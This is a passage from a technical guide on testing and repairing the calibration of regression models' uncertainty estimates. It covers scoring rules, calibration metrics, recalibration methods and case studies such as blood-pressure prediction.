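When outcomes are dependent, a test set is less informative than its size suggests, and the loss differs between tests. Suppose the z-scores of 400 successive forecasts are Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours that halves with each further step. The mean z-score then varies as much as it would with about 130 independent outcomes, ZMS as much as with 240, and the number of outcomes inside their 95% intervals as much as with 290. If σ is correct, a two-sided 5% test of ZMS that assumes independence rejects it 13% of the time, and the same kind of test on the mean z-score falsely detects bias 26% of the time.

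For other data, the analyst can keep only outcomes that are far enough apart. LeDuc uses every hundredth time step, so 400 usable outcomes would take 40,000 steps. Gneiting and Resin assume independent data for their tests, but point to other tests that allow for serial dependence.

A shared reference sample also creates dependence. Some models compute their uncertainty by comparing each new error with a list of past errors, so the chance features of that list affect every PIT value. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) shows that the usual KS limits are wrong in this case and that a two-sample test is more accurate. With 400 past errors and 400 new outcomes, the ordinary 5% test would reject a correct model about 32% of the time. If the list is a moving window of recent errors, the PIT values become correlated and vary too little.

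E-values are better suited to outcomes that are dependent over time. The product of one-step e-values remains valid as long as each interval has the right coverage given everything that happened before, so Valentin could monitor the robot at every step. This coverage condition is stricter than correct average coverage, so a model whose misses cluster can trigger the alarm even if its total number of misses is right.

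Simply multiplying all the e-values together fails for forecasts several steps ahead, because the same unexpected events affect neighbouring forecasts. For forecasts h steps ahead, Arnold and colleagues split the outcomes into h interleaved series, multiply the e-values within each series, and average the h products. This average is valid at a time fixed in advance. Continuous monitoring instead uses the average of the highest values the products have reached so far, and needs an alarm threshold higher by a factor of e × ln h (with e = 2.718). In monthly data, the threshold of 20 rises to about 60 for forecasts three months ahead and about 135 for forecasts a year ahead.

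In the first section's example of 40 objects measured ten times each, multiplying all 400 e-values would count nearly the same error ten times for each object. The analyst can instead average the ten e-values for each object and multiply the 40 averages, because an average of e-values is valid however strongly they depend on each other. Averaging can also combine e-values from several nominal levels without a Bonferroni correction.

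## Why calibration scores disagree when models are compared

The rules in the previous section accept or reject one model at a time. Someone choosing among several models usually ranks them by a single score, and many popular scores combine calibration with accuracy (how close the predicted means are to the outcomes). Two such scores can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, even when both are calculated correctly.

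### Four scores that combine calibration with accuracy or width

Lower values are better for all four. The first is the Gaussian NLL, the training loss from the first section. The second is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution F and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

For a Gaussian prediction, CRPS equals σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where φ is the standard normal density. For a prediction with no spread, it is the absolute error, so CRPS has the same unit as the outcome.

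The interval score needs only a prediction interval. For a central interval with nominal level 1 − α, the score is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. At the 95% level, 2/α is 40. The prediction 20 ± 3 has a 95% interval 11.8 units wide, and an outcome of 27 lies 1.12 units above it, so the score is 11.8 + 40 × 1.12, or 56.6. An outcome of 25 lies inside the interval and would score 11.8. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains how the interval score relates to CRPS, which combines the errors of the predicted quantiles at all levels rather than only two.

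The coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues proposed in 2011, also combines width and coverage:

- CWC = W if c ≥ λ
- CWC = W × (1 + e^(η(λ − c))) if c < λ

Here W is the average interval width divided by the range of the outcomes, c is the observed coverage, λ is the nominal level, and η sets the size of the penalty. Khosravi and colleagues suggest η = 50.

### What makes a score proper

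A score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The NLL and CRPS are strictly proper. The interval score is proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast with the right two quantiles reaches the minimum expected score, whatever its shape elsewhere.

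The CWC is not proper, and a forecaster can exploit it in several ways. Suppose a calibrated model is tested on 400 outcomes. The CWC is W with 380 hits but 2.13W with 379, so a single outcome can more than double the score. Overstating every σ by 10% makes fewer than 380 hits unlikely and lowers the expected CWC by more than a third, so the score rewards underconfidence.

A larger test set doesn't remove the incentive to misstate σ. Suppose the true σ is 1 for half the cases and 3 for the rest. Intervals that cover 97.9% of the cases with σ = 1 and 92.1% of those with σ = 3 still cover 95% overall. They are about 3% narrower on average than correct 95% intervals and have a better CWC, although they are overconfident where the errors are large. Intervals of zero width get a CWC of 0, the best possible value, even though they contain none of the outcomes.

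### Why a less calibrated model can win on a proper score

The expected value of a proper score has two parts, which Waghmare and Ziegel call entropy and divergence. The entropy is the expected score of the true distribution, and it grows with the noise left in the outcomes once the inputs are known. The divergence is the extra penalty for predicting a different distribution. Better inputs leave less noise, so a model that uses them can score better than a model with worse inputs, even if it is less well calibrated.

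Suppose one model's errors are 1.2 times as large as stated, as in the running example, and a second model is calibrated but has larger errors. The table shows how much larger the second model's errors can be before its expected score is worse, assuming unbiased Gaussian errors and a constant σ.

| Score | Extra error that cancels the advantage of calibration |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.8% |
| NLL | 3.8% |
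| Interval score at 95% | 6.6% |

If the calibrated model's errors are 5% larger, it scores worse on CRPS and NLL but better on the interval score. It also scores better on coverage, ZMS and ENCE, which don't measure accuracy. More data would not settle the disagreement because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. The choice of score therefore has to depend on how the forecasts will be used.

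CRPS is especially insensitive to errors in σ. A Gaussian forecast with the right mean and the right σ has an expected CRPS of 0.564 times the true standard deviation. If σ is instead set to zero, the expected CRPS rises by only 41%, to 0.798 times the true standard deviation, whereas the NLL becomes infinite. The NLL's large penalties make it less robust, a drawback Dai and colleagues mention. A single error of ten predicted standard deviations adds about 50 to the total NLL, as much as 36 ordinary outcomes together.

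*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* shows that remapping the PIT values can improve the expected NLL by at most the divergence of their distribution from uniformity, so a nearly calibrated forecast has little to gain. In the running example, the limit is 0.038. In a case-by-case comparison of the original and corrected forecasts over 400 outcomes, this gain would be only 2.4 standard errors from zero, although ZMS is 6.2 standard errors from its target. Proper scores are therefore better for ranking forecasts than for detecting a wrong σ.

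### A benchmark of thirteen metrics

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, by Jelke Wibbeke and colleagues, compares calibration metrics. They trained an ensemble of five neural networks on each of 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets, keeping 30% of each for testing. The real data sets have between 164 and 34,941 cases, and the synthetic ones have 1,000 each and no noise. The benchmark includes ten calibration metrics, as well as the RMSE, sharpness and the pinball loss, which measures errors in predicted quantiles.

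They first ranked the data sets by each metric and correlated the rankings. On the real data, the RMSE, sharpness, NLL, CRPS, interval score and pinball loss gave similar rankings. A second group contained the score of Kuleshov and colleagues, an average coverage error, QCE and, more loosely, ENCE. Coverage at 95%, CWC and UCE belonged to neither group. Some metrics in the first group correlated negatively with metrics in the second, so data sets that ranked well by one tended to rank poorly by the other.

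This is weaker evidence of serious inconsistency than Wibbeke and colleagues take it to be, because they compare data sets rather than models. Noisy outcomes, or outcomes in small units such as millimetres, give a high RMSE, CRPS and interval score however well calibrated the model is. The appendix describes rescaling the inputs but not the outcomes, so the scores in the first group may agree partly because they all depend on the outcome's scale. Propriety can't be what unites the group, because sharpness is not a proper score. A forecaster can improve it by shrinking every σ.

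In their next experiment, which is closer to what users do, Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the models for the real data sets: isotonic regression, variance scaling, and two methods based on Gaussian processes. They counted a metric as improved or worsened only if it changed by more than 3%. For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one metric improved and another got worse, so an author who wanted to promote a recalibration method could almost always have found a metric that supported it. The proper scores often showed no change.

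### Why a threshold of 3% favours ENCE and CWC

To find out which metrics were right, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated predictions that were calibrated by construction, then distorted them in four ways. They reduced every σ by 10%, multiplied σ by factors between 0.9 and 1.1, multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9, and varied both the means and σ. ENCE, CWC and UCE detected the distortions most consistently. The researchers recommend ENCE as the practical choice and call CWC the most reliable metric.

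The first kind of damage shows how much the 3% threshold matters. The table gives expected scores for 400 Gaussian outcomes with a true standard deviation of 1. CWC values are expressed as multiples of W for the correct intervals.

| Metric | Correct σ | σ understated by 10% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.566 | +0.3% |
| NLL | 1.419 | 1.431 | +0.8% |
| Interval score at 95% | 4.68 | 4.78 | +2.2% |
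| ENCE, ten bins | 0.09 | 0.13 | about +50% |
| CWC at 95% | 1.8 | 5.4 | about +200% |

None of the three proper scores rises by 3%, so with enough data they can't detect this fault. CRPS rises by 3% only when σ is 32% too small or 38% too large. The scores rise by small percentages because entropy makes up most of a proper score. A calibrated model's ENCE, by contrast, consists only of noise and is close to zero, so even a small increase is a large percentage of it.

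The percentage change in NLL also depends on the unit of measurement, because changing the unit adds a constant to the score. If the true σ is 1 metre, the fault raises the NLL by 0.8%. In centimetres, the same fault raises it by 0.2%. With a true σ of 0.25, the correct NLL is only 0.03, and the fault raises it by more than a third. The absolute increase is 0.012 in all three cases. A fair comparison would divide each metric's change by its standard error instead of its starting value.

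### Whether shrinking the predictions made them worse

When Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9, most proper scores improved on some data sets. They treat this as a misjudgement. But their simulation generates each prediction as ŷ = y + σε, where y is the real outcome and ε is standard Gaussian noise. These predictions are too extreme on average, because the highest ones tend to have the largest positive noise. Moving them towards the middle of the outcomes would improve them, and multiplying by 0.9 can have the same effect.

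After the multiplication, the error is 0.9σε − 0.1y, and the mean squared error changes

from E[σ²] to 0.81 E[σ²] + 0.01 E[y²].

The second value is smaller whenever E[y²] is less than 19 E[σ²], meaning the outcomes are typically less than about 4.4 times σ. In that case the predictions are more accurate.

Multiplying the predictions by 0.9 can lower or raise the RMSE, depending partly on the outcome's unit, because the simulation's formula for σ includes a sine term that reaches 1 in whatever unit is used. If the outcomes are fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the RMSE falls by about 10%. If the same outcomes are expressed as percentages, it rises by about 20%. For the fractions, CRPS improves because the forecasts are better, but ENCE can get worse because σ is now too large for the smaller errors. These results are consistent because CRPS doesn't measure calibration alone.

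The same formula also makes the damage unusually easy to detect with some metrics. It adds random noise to σ and replaces negative results with a tiny positive constant, which happens in about one in seven cases for the percentages. In these cases, the prediction almost equals the outcome and σ is almost zero. Multiplying the predictions by 0.9 creates errors of 5 percentage points on average, which are enormous relative to σ. These errors fill the lowest ENCE bin and turn all these cases into misses, which multiplies the CWC by hundreds. They also greatly increase the NLL, the one proper score that Wibbeke and colleagues found reliable in this test. Real models rarely assign near-zero uncertainty to a seventh of their predictions, so the result is weak evidence of how the metrics would respond to ordinary bias.

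ENCE therefore deserves a narrower recommendation. It responds clearly to a σ that is wrong by a constant factor, has no unit, and works well for comparing one model before and after recalibration with the same outcomes and bins. But no fixed ENCE value shows that a model is calibrated. In the table above, a correct σ scores 0.09 through chance alone. With 10,000 outcomes, a calibrated model would score about 0.02, and 0.09 would mean that the errors differ from the stated size by about 9%. ENCE also can't rank models by accuracy, because doubling every error and every σ leaves it unchanged. The CWC has a bigger problem because a forecaster can improve it by misstating σ, and the benchmark did not test for this.

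### Two studies that preferred other metrics

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, compared the coverage-based calibration error of Kuleshov and colleagues with the NLL and two ranking metrics, which measure whether predictions with larger σ have larger errors. They preferred the calibration error. It has a clear best value of 0, and it stabilized fastest as the sample grew from 8 to 65,536 outcomes on one synthetic problem. Both properties are useful, but a metric can be stable because it is insensitive, and this one misses opposite faults that cancel out.

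Two of their experiments show the drawback this preference can have. In one, the training data had a gap that the test data covered. An ensemble had a calibration error of 0.015 and an NLL of 36.4, while an energy-based model, which learns a density of any shape, had 0.030 and 31.2. Each model was better on one metric, but both had very poor NLLs compared with the true distribution's −1.6. Calibration error depends on how many outcomes fall far outside the forecast, but not on how far outside they are.

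The second experiment used a network that estimates depth from pairs of camera images. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues added more and more noise to the images.

| Noise level | Average prediction error | NLL | Coverage-based calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 0.00052 | 0.266 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 0.00074 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 0.00121 | 0.169 |

The network has its lowest calibration error on very noisy images. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network's training method handles noise well. The result does suggest that the stated uncertainty matched the prediction errors better as those errors grew, but a user who looked only at calibration error would choose the conditions with more than five times the prediction error.

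Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, preferred the binned plot of actual against predicted error size. They trained nine random forests to predict logP, using training sets of 100 to 150,000 molecules, and tested each on 5,000 other molecules. The miscalibration area was at most 0.01 for the seven forests with the most training data. The binned plots showed that all seven understated small uncertainties and overstated large ones, but these errors cancelled out when the area was calculated.

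They also separated the effects of accuracy and calibration on the NLL. For each forest, they simulated errors from the stated σ and computed the NLL that a calibrated model with that σ would have.

| Training molecules | RMSE | NLL | Simulated NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.29 | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| 150,000 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 1.09 |

As the training set grows from 1,000 to 150,000 molecules, the NLL falls by 0.31 but stays 0.02 from its simulated value. Average calibration has not improved, so the whole gain comes from smaller errors and correspondingly smaller σ. For the forest trained on 100 molecules, the NLL exceeds its simulated value by 0.27, which corresponds to a ZMS of about 1.54 and errors 24% larger than predicted.

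The rank correlation between σ and the absolute errors can be just as misleading. Rasmussen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 for a network that predicts the ionisation energies of metal compounds, higher than for any of their logP models. The variance of the network's z-scores was 1.03, and its NLL was within 0.01 of the simulated value. Yet the binned plot had a slope of 0.27 instead of 1, because the network's large uncertainties were much too large. Even a perfect σ gives only a modest rank correlation, since a prediction with a large σ often has a small error by chance. In their simulation with correct σ between 0.5 and 1.5, the rank correlation was only 0.31.

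The binned plot is the most informative of these options, but it doesn't rank models, and a straight line fitted to it can hide a fault. The line for one of the logP networks had a slope of 1.12 and an intercept of −0.05, both close to ideal, even though the points hardly followed it. Rasmussen and colleagues put 250 molecules in each bin, and a test set of 400 outcomes would fill only one such bin.

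### Which numbers to report together

If two equally good models are compared on five unrelated metrics, each has a 97% chance of winning on at least one. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers the figure, but a researcher who chooses the metric after seeing the results can still usually find a favourable one. Restricting the choice to proper scores doesn't solve this. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables, reports seven kinds of proper score because it serves no single application. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* compared eight uncertainty methods for pulse signals and found that the best method depended on the metric and on whether it was computed over the whole test set or small groups.

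Reporting a fixed set of metrics prevents this if each fault that one metric misses shows up in another. The following set meets that condition for a Gaussian regressor.

| Report for every model | Fault that could stay hidden without it |
|---|---|
| RMSE | large errors with a correctly large σ |
| Mean z-score, and misses on each side of the 95% interval | bias that an overstated σ compensates |
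| ZMS with its confidence interval | a σ that is wrong by a constant factor |
| Binned plot, with ENCE, the number of bins and a calibrated reference value | opposite faults at small and large σ |
| One proper score, for the stated σ and for a constant σ | a σ that varies but doesn't follow the errors |

The constant σ in the last row is the RMSE of the same model on separate data. Both versions have the same predicted means, so the constant σ gives the proper score a reference that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. The model from the section on small and large uncertainties, which assigns σ = 1 to half the cases and σ = 2 to the rest, has a ZMS of exactly 1, but its NLL is 0.16 higher than with a constant σ. With 400 outcomes, that difference is eight standard errors, so the varying σ is clearly worse than a constant one.

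Evaluators should choose the proper score before the test, based on how people will use the forecasts. The interval score suits users who act on intervals, and the NLL suits those for whom a very large unexpected error would be especially harmful. CRPS suits users who care mainly about typical errors in the outcome's own unit, provided that the evaluator checks σ with another measure. Evaluators also need to fix the number of bins, the nominal level and any subgroups in advance, because choosing them afterward would let evaluators choose among results.

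Models should also receive the same recalibration on separate data before anyone ranks them. In the earlier comparison, the calibrated model has 5% larger errors but a better (lower) interval score, 4.91 against 4.98. Multiplying the other model's σ by 1.2 lowers its score to 4.68 and reverses the ranking. Without this correction, a user relying on the interval score would choose the model with the larger errors.

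## What to do after a pass or a failure

Different faults can cause the same failure but need different repairs. In the running example, the errors are unbiased, so a ZMS of 1.44 means that σ is too small by a factor of 1.2. But ZMS is also 1.44 if σ correctly describes the scatter and every prediction is too low by 0.66σ, because 1 + 0.66² ≈ 1.44. Multiplying σ by 1.2 brings ZMS to 1 in both cases, but in the second it leaves the bias in place and makes the intervals 20% wider than they need to be. Coverage at the 95% level is then 95.3%, which looks right, although about 18 of 400 outcomes lie above their intervals and hardly any below. An analyst should check the mean z-score before changing σ, because in the biased case it would be 13 standard errors from zero.

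| Test results | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean z-score far from 0 | predictions too high or too low on average | subtract the average error, then repeat the other tests |
| ZMS above 1 by a similar amount in every bin of σ | σ learned from training errors, or measurement noise left out | multiply σ by √ZMS |
| ZMS far above 1 because of a few cases | a few σ close to zero, or faulty measurements | inspect those cases |
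| ZMS near 1, wrong coverage | errors not Gaussian, or σ too small for some cases and too large for others | compute ZMS within bins of σ; if it is right there, change the shape of the distribution |
| ZMS near 1 overall, wrong within bins of σ | σ does not follow the size of the errors | rescale σ within bins |
| ZMS right within bins of σ, wrong for some inputs | the model gives the same σ to inputs with different error sizes | rescale σ by group of inputs, or retrain |
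| Good results on the test set, bad results in use | new cases differ from the test cases | collect outcomes for the new cases |

Haußmann and colleagues caution that errors may be heavy-tailed or skewed because the outcomes themselves are not Gaussian, rather than because the method is at fault. In that case σ can stay as it is, and only the assumption that μ and σ describe a Gaussian is wrong.

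### Repairs, and what each can fix

The simplest repair is to multiply every σ by one constant. Levi and colleagues choose the constant that minimises the NLL on a separate recalibration set. For Gaussian predictions, this constant is √ZMS. In the running example it is 1.2, and an estimate from 400 recalibration outcomes has a standard error of about 0.04. They prefer this method to more flexible ones because it overfits less and sets no minimum or maximum for σ.

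Two details can cause mistakes when programming this rescaling. Harris and colleagues apply their constant to the variance, so for the running example it would be 1.44. Multiplying σ by 1.44 would make the model underconfident, with errors only 83% as large as stated. The formula printed in Levi and colleagues' 2019 paper has a minus sign before the squared errors where there should be a plus, so software that minimised it as printed would shrink σ to zero.

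Multiplying every predicted uncertainty by the same constant cannot correct a model whose uncertainties are too small for some cases and too large for others. The model from the section on small and large uncertainties predicts σ = 1 for half the cases and σ = 2 for the rest, while the true values are 1.3 and 1.11. Its ZMS is already 1, so the constant is 1 and rescaling leaves the predicted uncertainties unchanged.

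Harris and colleagues describe a repair for this fault that sorts the recalibration cases into bins by predicted variance and replaces the variance in each bin with the mean squared error observed there. For this model, σ = 1 becomes about 1.3 and σ = 2 becomes about 1.11. The same method works with groups of inputs. The electricity-demand model that predicts σ = 2 every day would get σ = 1.5 for mild days and σ = 2.4 for hot ones.

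Rescaling σ separately in more bins requires more data. With 40 outcomes per bin, each new σ has a chance error of about 11%, so rescaling an already calibrated model in ten bins would make its calibration worse.

Isotonic regression on the variances chooses the bins from the data and never lets the new variance fall as the stated variance rises. The model with two values of σ has smaller errors where its σ is larger, so the fit merges the two groups and gives every case a σ of about 1.21. This is a large improvement, but σ is still 7% too small for the first half and 9% too large for the second.

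Kuleshov and colleagues instead apply isotonic regression to the PIT values, which changes the whole predicted distribution. In the running example, about 57 of 400 PIT values lie below 0.1, so the repaired distribution puts 14% of its probability below the old 10% quantile. The method can correct heavy tails or skewness if the shape is the same for all cases, but it can't correct the far tails, because 400 recalibration outcomes usually include none beyond the true 99.9% quantile.

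Conformal prediction corrects intervals without assuming a shape for the error distribution. For 95% intervals, the analyst computes |y − μ|/σ for 400 recalibration outcomes and takes the 381st smallest value, q. The new interval is μ ± qσ. In the running example, q is about 2.35 instead of 1.96. If recalibration cases and new cases are interchangeable, the average coverage is at least 95% and exceeds it by at most 1/401. This method gives an interval at only one level, so software that needs a variance, such as a Kalman filter, cannot use it directly.

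The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals after each repair, with enough recalibration data to make chance errors negligible.

| Repair | Running example | Cases with stated σ = 1 | Cases with stated σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 86.8% | over 99.9% |
| One constant | 95% | 86.8% | over 99.9% |
| Rescaling within bins of σ | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Isotonic regression on variances | 95% | 93.2% | 96.7% |
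| Isotonic regression on PIT values | 95% | 90.0% | over 99.9% |
| Conformal intervals μ ± qσ | 95% | 90.0% | over 99.9% |

The last two methods reach 95% coverage on average for the model with two values of σ, but only because the excess in one half offsets the shortfall in the other.

### Why a repaired model needs new outcomes

Each repair forces some statistic to its target on the data used to fit the repair. For example, choosing a single constant by minimising the NLL gives a ZMS of exactly 1 on those data, as the section on error sizes explained. This happens even if the model's σ are random numbers, so a ZMS of 1 on the recalibration data shows only that the software found the minimum.

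Rescaling σ within bins sets ENCE to exactly 0 on the recalibration data when the same bins are used. Isotonic regression on the PIT values always puts the coverage curve for those data on the diagonal. A 95% conformal interval contains 381 of its 400 recalibration outcomes by construction. Statistics that the repair did not fit are still partly informative. For example, after rescaling by one constant, a binned plot of the same data can still show that σ is too small at one end of its range and too large at the other.

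An analyst with only 400 outcomes could use 200 to estimate the constant and 200 to test the result. The constant then has a standard error of 5%, and the ordinary chi-square test of ZMS rejects the repaired model about 17% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. The extra rejections reflect a real but small error in the repaired σ, and a tolerance of a few percent prevents them. If the retest fails and the analyst changes the repair again, the second 200 outcomes have also influenced the repair and no longer provide an independent test.

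### Noise and lack of knowledge can cancel

If a model passes on fresh outcomes, its σ is about the right total size. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, argue that a pass shows less than many researchers assume. An outcome differs from its prediction partly because outcomes are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) and partly because the model has not learned the true function (epistemic uncertainty), and a test set contains only the sum of these two errors.

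In the first section's ensemble example, the model's own error had a standard deviation of 1 unit and the measurement noise 3 units, for a total of √10. If the two estimates were swapped, with 3 units for the model's error and 1 for the noise, the total would be the same and the model would still pass every test in this reference. Its users would then expect more training data to remove up to 90% of the variance, when it could remove at most 10%.

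Sluijterman and colleagues also argue that judging a method's confidence intervals requires many training sets rather than a single training run. Suppose the true function is f(x) = ax, and a valid method produces a 95% confidence interval for a. Multiplying its ends by x gives an interval for the function at every input. If the interval for a contains the true value, all these intervals contain the true function, and otherwise none do (except at x = 0). Coverage of the true function on a test set is therefore 100% or 0%, even though the method is valid. Neural networks are more flexible than a straight line, but their errors at different inputs also depend on shared weights.

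Sluijterman and colleagues tested the argument on simulated data, for which they knew the true function. They compared the bootstrap, which trains 50 networks on resampled data, with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes 100 predictions with one network, randomly switching off some of its units each time. In the simplest simulation, with constant noise and 1,000 training points, both methods' prediction intervals had nearly the right coverage in all 100 repetitions. But their confidence intervals for the true function contained it every time at some inputs and hardly ever at others.

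They then made the noise vary with the input. In a further simulation, they built an artificial version of a data set of Boston house prices, using random forests as the true mean and variance. The table gives the average coverage and the root-mean-square gap between the coverage at a single input and the nominal level.

| Simulation and measure | Bootstrap | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Varying noise, 90% prediction intervals: average coverage | 86% | 83% |
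| Varying noise, 90% prediction intervals: typical gap | 10 points | 7 points |
| House prices, 80% prediction intervals: typical gap | 18 points | 17 points |
| House prices, 80% confidence intervals: typical gap | 38 points | 20 points |

When the noise varies, the bootstrap's average coverage is closer to 90% than dropout's, but its coverage at individual inputs is worse. Most of dropout's gap from 90% is a shortfall common to all inputs, which a single constant could reduce.

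Another simulation had few training points in the middle of the input range. On one test set of 1,000 outcomes, the 80% prediction intervals covered 86.8% with the bootstrap and 83.1% with dropout. Dropout was closer to 80%, although both would fail a two-sided test. But the bootstrap's confidence intervals correctly widened where training data were scarce, while dropout's narrowed. Dropout would therefore have been the wrong choice for using model uncertainty to flag unfamiliar inputs, despite its better coverage.

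The earlier checks address the criticism about averaging over inputs, since grouping by inputs or training a classifier to predict misses can detect many of the faults that averaging hides. They do not resolve the cancellation between noise and model error. Sluijterman and colleagues concede that this cancellation may not matter to someone who only needs predictions for one data set. But it matters to a physicist who wants to know the true function rather than predict the next noisy measurement, and to anyone deciding whether to collect more data.

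One recommendation is to test methods on simulated outcomes, repeating the training at least 100 times. Particle physicists run similar tests, called multiclosure tests. As Haußmann and colleagues describe them, the analyst generates many synthetic data sets from a known reference model, repeats the entire fit on each, and compares the deviations from the known truth with the stated uncertainties. The ratio of squared deviations to stated variances should average 1, as ZMS should. Such a test evaluates the fitting procedure rather than one fitted model, and its result applies to real data only if the synthetic data resemble the real data.

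### Measuring each input twice

Two independent outcomes per input make it possible to separate noise from model error in real data. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a calibrated model's variance is the average true noise variance plus the variance of the true means, both taken over all inputs that the model cannot tell apart. With one outcome per input, a model can learn only the sum.

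The paper therefore proposes training a model on pairs of outcomes. The model predicts the first outcome, then takes a first outcome as an extra input and predicts the second. Noise in independent measurements is uncorrelated, so if the extra input changes the second prediction, the model must have merged inputs with different true means. If the model is calibrated for pairs, the covariance between the two predicted outcomes equals the variance of those means. Duplicating single outcomes to make pairs does not work, because the covariance then equals the total variance.

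The same idea gives a simple check when the test set has repeated measurements. The average product of the model's two errors at each input estimates its mean squared error relative to the true function, and half the average squared difference between the two outcomes estimates the noise variance. In the example with a model error of 1 unit and noise of 3, the two estimates should be near 1 and 9. With 400 pairs, the first has a standard error of about 0.5, which is easily small enough to reject the model that predicts 9 and 1.

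### Flow models that present lack of knowledge as noise

Conditional flow models generate possible outcomes by moving random numbers along a learned velocity field. Sharma and colleagues found that when such a model has not learned the fine detail of a function, its samples spread out to cover the missing detail. In one experiment, the true mean was sin(10c) + sin(75c) for an input c, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that had learned only the slow wave would miss the fast wave, sin(75c), which has a standard deviation of 0.71. To be calibrated, the model would need a total predicted σ of about 0.71, seven times that of the real noise.

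Across their synthetic functions, training methods and amounts of smoothing, the excess variance correlated at 0.85 with the squared error of the predicted mean. They also prove, for an idealised model, that the average stated variance is at least the true variance plus that squared error. This happens because smoothing mixes the outcome distributions of neighbouring inputs. The result is close to the decomposition for calibrated models above, with neighbouring inputs in place of indistinguishable ones.

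Coverage stayed near or above its nominal level in tests on robot control and on cell responses to drugs and genetic changes until the model began to overfit. Once the training and validation losses diverged, coverage on the validation data fell. Four other methods, including dropout and ensembles, were much less well calibrated on the synthetic task. Underfit flow models can therefore legitimately pass a coverage check, since their total uncertainty is about right. But their samples look the same whether the spread comes from noise or from detail that more training would resolve. Sharma and colleagues stress that their theorem does not guarantee coverage and does not apply to every trained network.

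### When new cases differ from the test cases

A pass also applies only to cases like those tested. Cham and colleagues fitted equations to 109 problems involving chemical reactions, populations, materials and oscillators, and gave each equation's predictions a fixed-width 90% conformal interval. On new inputs within the training range, the intervals covered 88% to 90% of outcomes, depending on the method. Beyond the training range, they covered 37% to 67%.

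The widths were based on errors within the training range, but the errors beyond it were far larger. For the most accurate search method, the median normalised squared error grew 3,000-fold, from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁵.

Cham and colleagues then kept up to 24 competing equations for each problem and made the interval width proportional to their disagreement. For that search method, coverage beyond the training range rose from 63% to 96%. Within the range, coverage was 90% with either kind of interval, so testing only there would not have revealed the difference. With another search method, however, the new intervals covered only 76% beyond the range, because competing equations can give similar predictions that are all wrong.

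If the predicted uncertainty is wrong because the population has changed, collecting more data from the original population does not fix it. Haußmann and colleagues note that such a change usually calls for new data, recalibration or specialist knowledge. The best protection is a test set that differs from the training data in the way future cases will, such as one drawn from other hospitals, later years or more extreme inputs.

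### Blood pressure from pulse sensors

Photoplethysmography measures the pulse by shining light on the skin. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* used ten-second segments of these signals, recorded during surgery, to predict blood pressure. One version of the task tested models on patients who also appeared in the training data, and the other tested them on new patients. The table gives the coverage of nominal 68.3% intervals for systolic pressure, before and after recalibration, for the larger of two networks.

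| Method and repair | Known patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, one constant | 75.6% → 70.4% | 68.3% → 63.5% |
| Single network, conformal | 65.5% → 68.3% | 64.9% → 58.9% |
| Quantile regression, conformal | 65.2% → 67.0% | 64.9% → 60.8% |

Recalibration brought coverage closer to its target for known patients but moved it further away for new ones. For new patients, it did less harm at the 95.4% level, where conformal recalibration of the single network slightly improved coverage. The researchers suspect that the recalibration patients were not similar enough to the test patients, and they draw no firm conclusions about which method is best for new patients.

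Chance alone may explain the result. The recalibration set for new patients has 16,200 segments but only 45 people. If all segments from one person had the same error, the fitted constant would be uncertain by about 11%. The ensemble's drop from 68.3% to 63.5% corresponds to shrinking σ by only about 9%. When cases come in groups, a recalibration set needs many groups, even if each group has many measurements.

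The ensemble's perfect 68.3% before recalibration is also an example of a pass with little practical value. Its average error on new patients was 12.3 mmHg, compared with 14.9 mmHg for predicting the same pressure for everyone. On known patients its intervals were too wide, but its average error was only 8.6 mmHg.

In their 2026 guide, Harris and colleagues draw on this experience to advise device makers and clinicians. They recommend first choosing a method that states uncertainty in the form the user needs. The developer then tries several settings and checks the reliability of each within bins of σ and within groups of inputs, such as signals of similar quality. The developer should choose the version with the best compromise between this local reliability and accuracy. Harris and colleagues generally prefer methods that include both noise and model uncertainty, because such methods seemed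 more reliable overall.

Their main example is a clinician who starts treatment only if the probability that a measured quantity exceeds a limit is more than 95%. If the limit is 140 mmHg and the model predicts 145 ± 3, the stated probability is 95.2% and treatment begins. If the model has the running example's fault, the correct prediction is 145 ± 3.6, which gives a probability of 91.8%, so the clinician should measure again.

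Harris and colleagues also call for better ways to measure the reliability of a single prediction. One outcome per input is not enough to do this without further assumptions, but repeated measurements can at least show whether σ is right for a particular patient. The test set of new patients has 144 people with an average of 400 segments each, so a developer could compute ZMS for each person and count how many have errors much larger than predicted.
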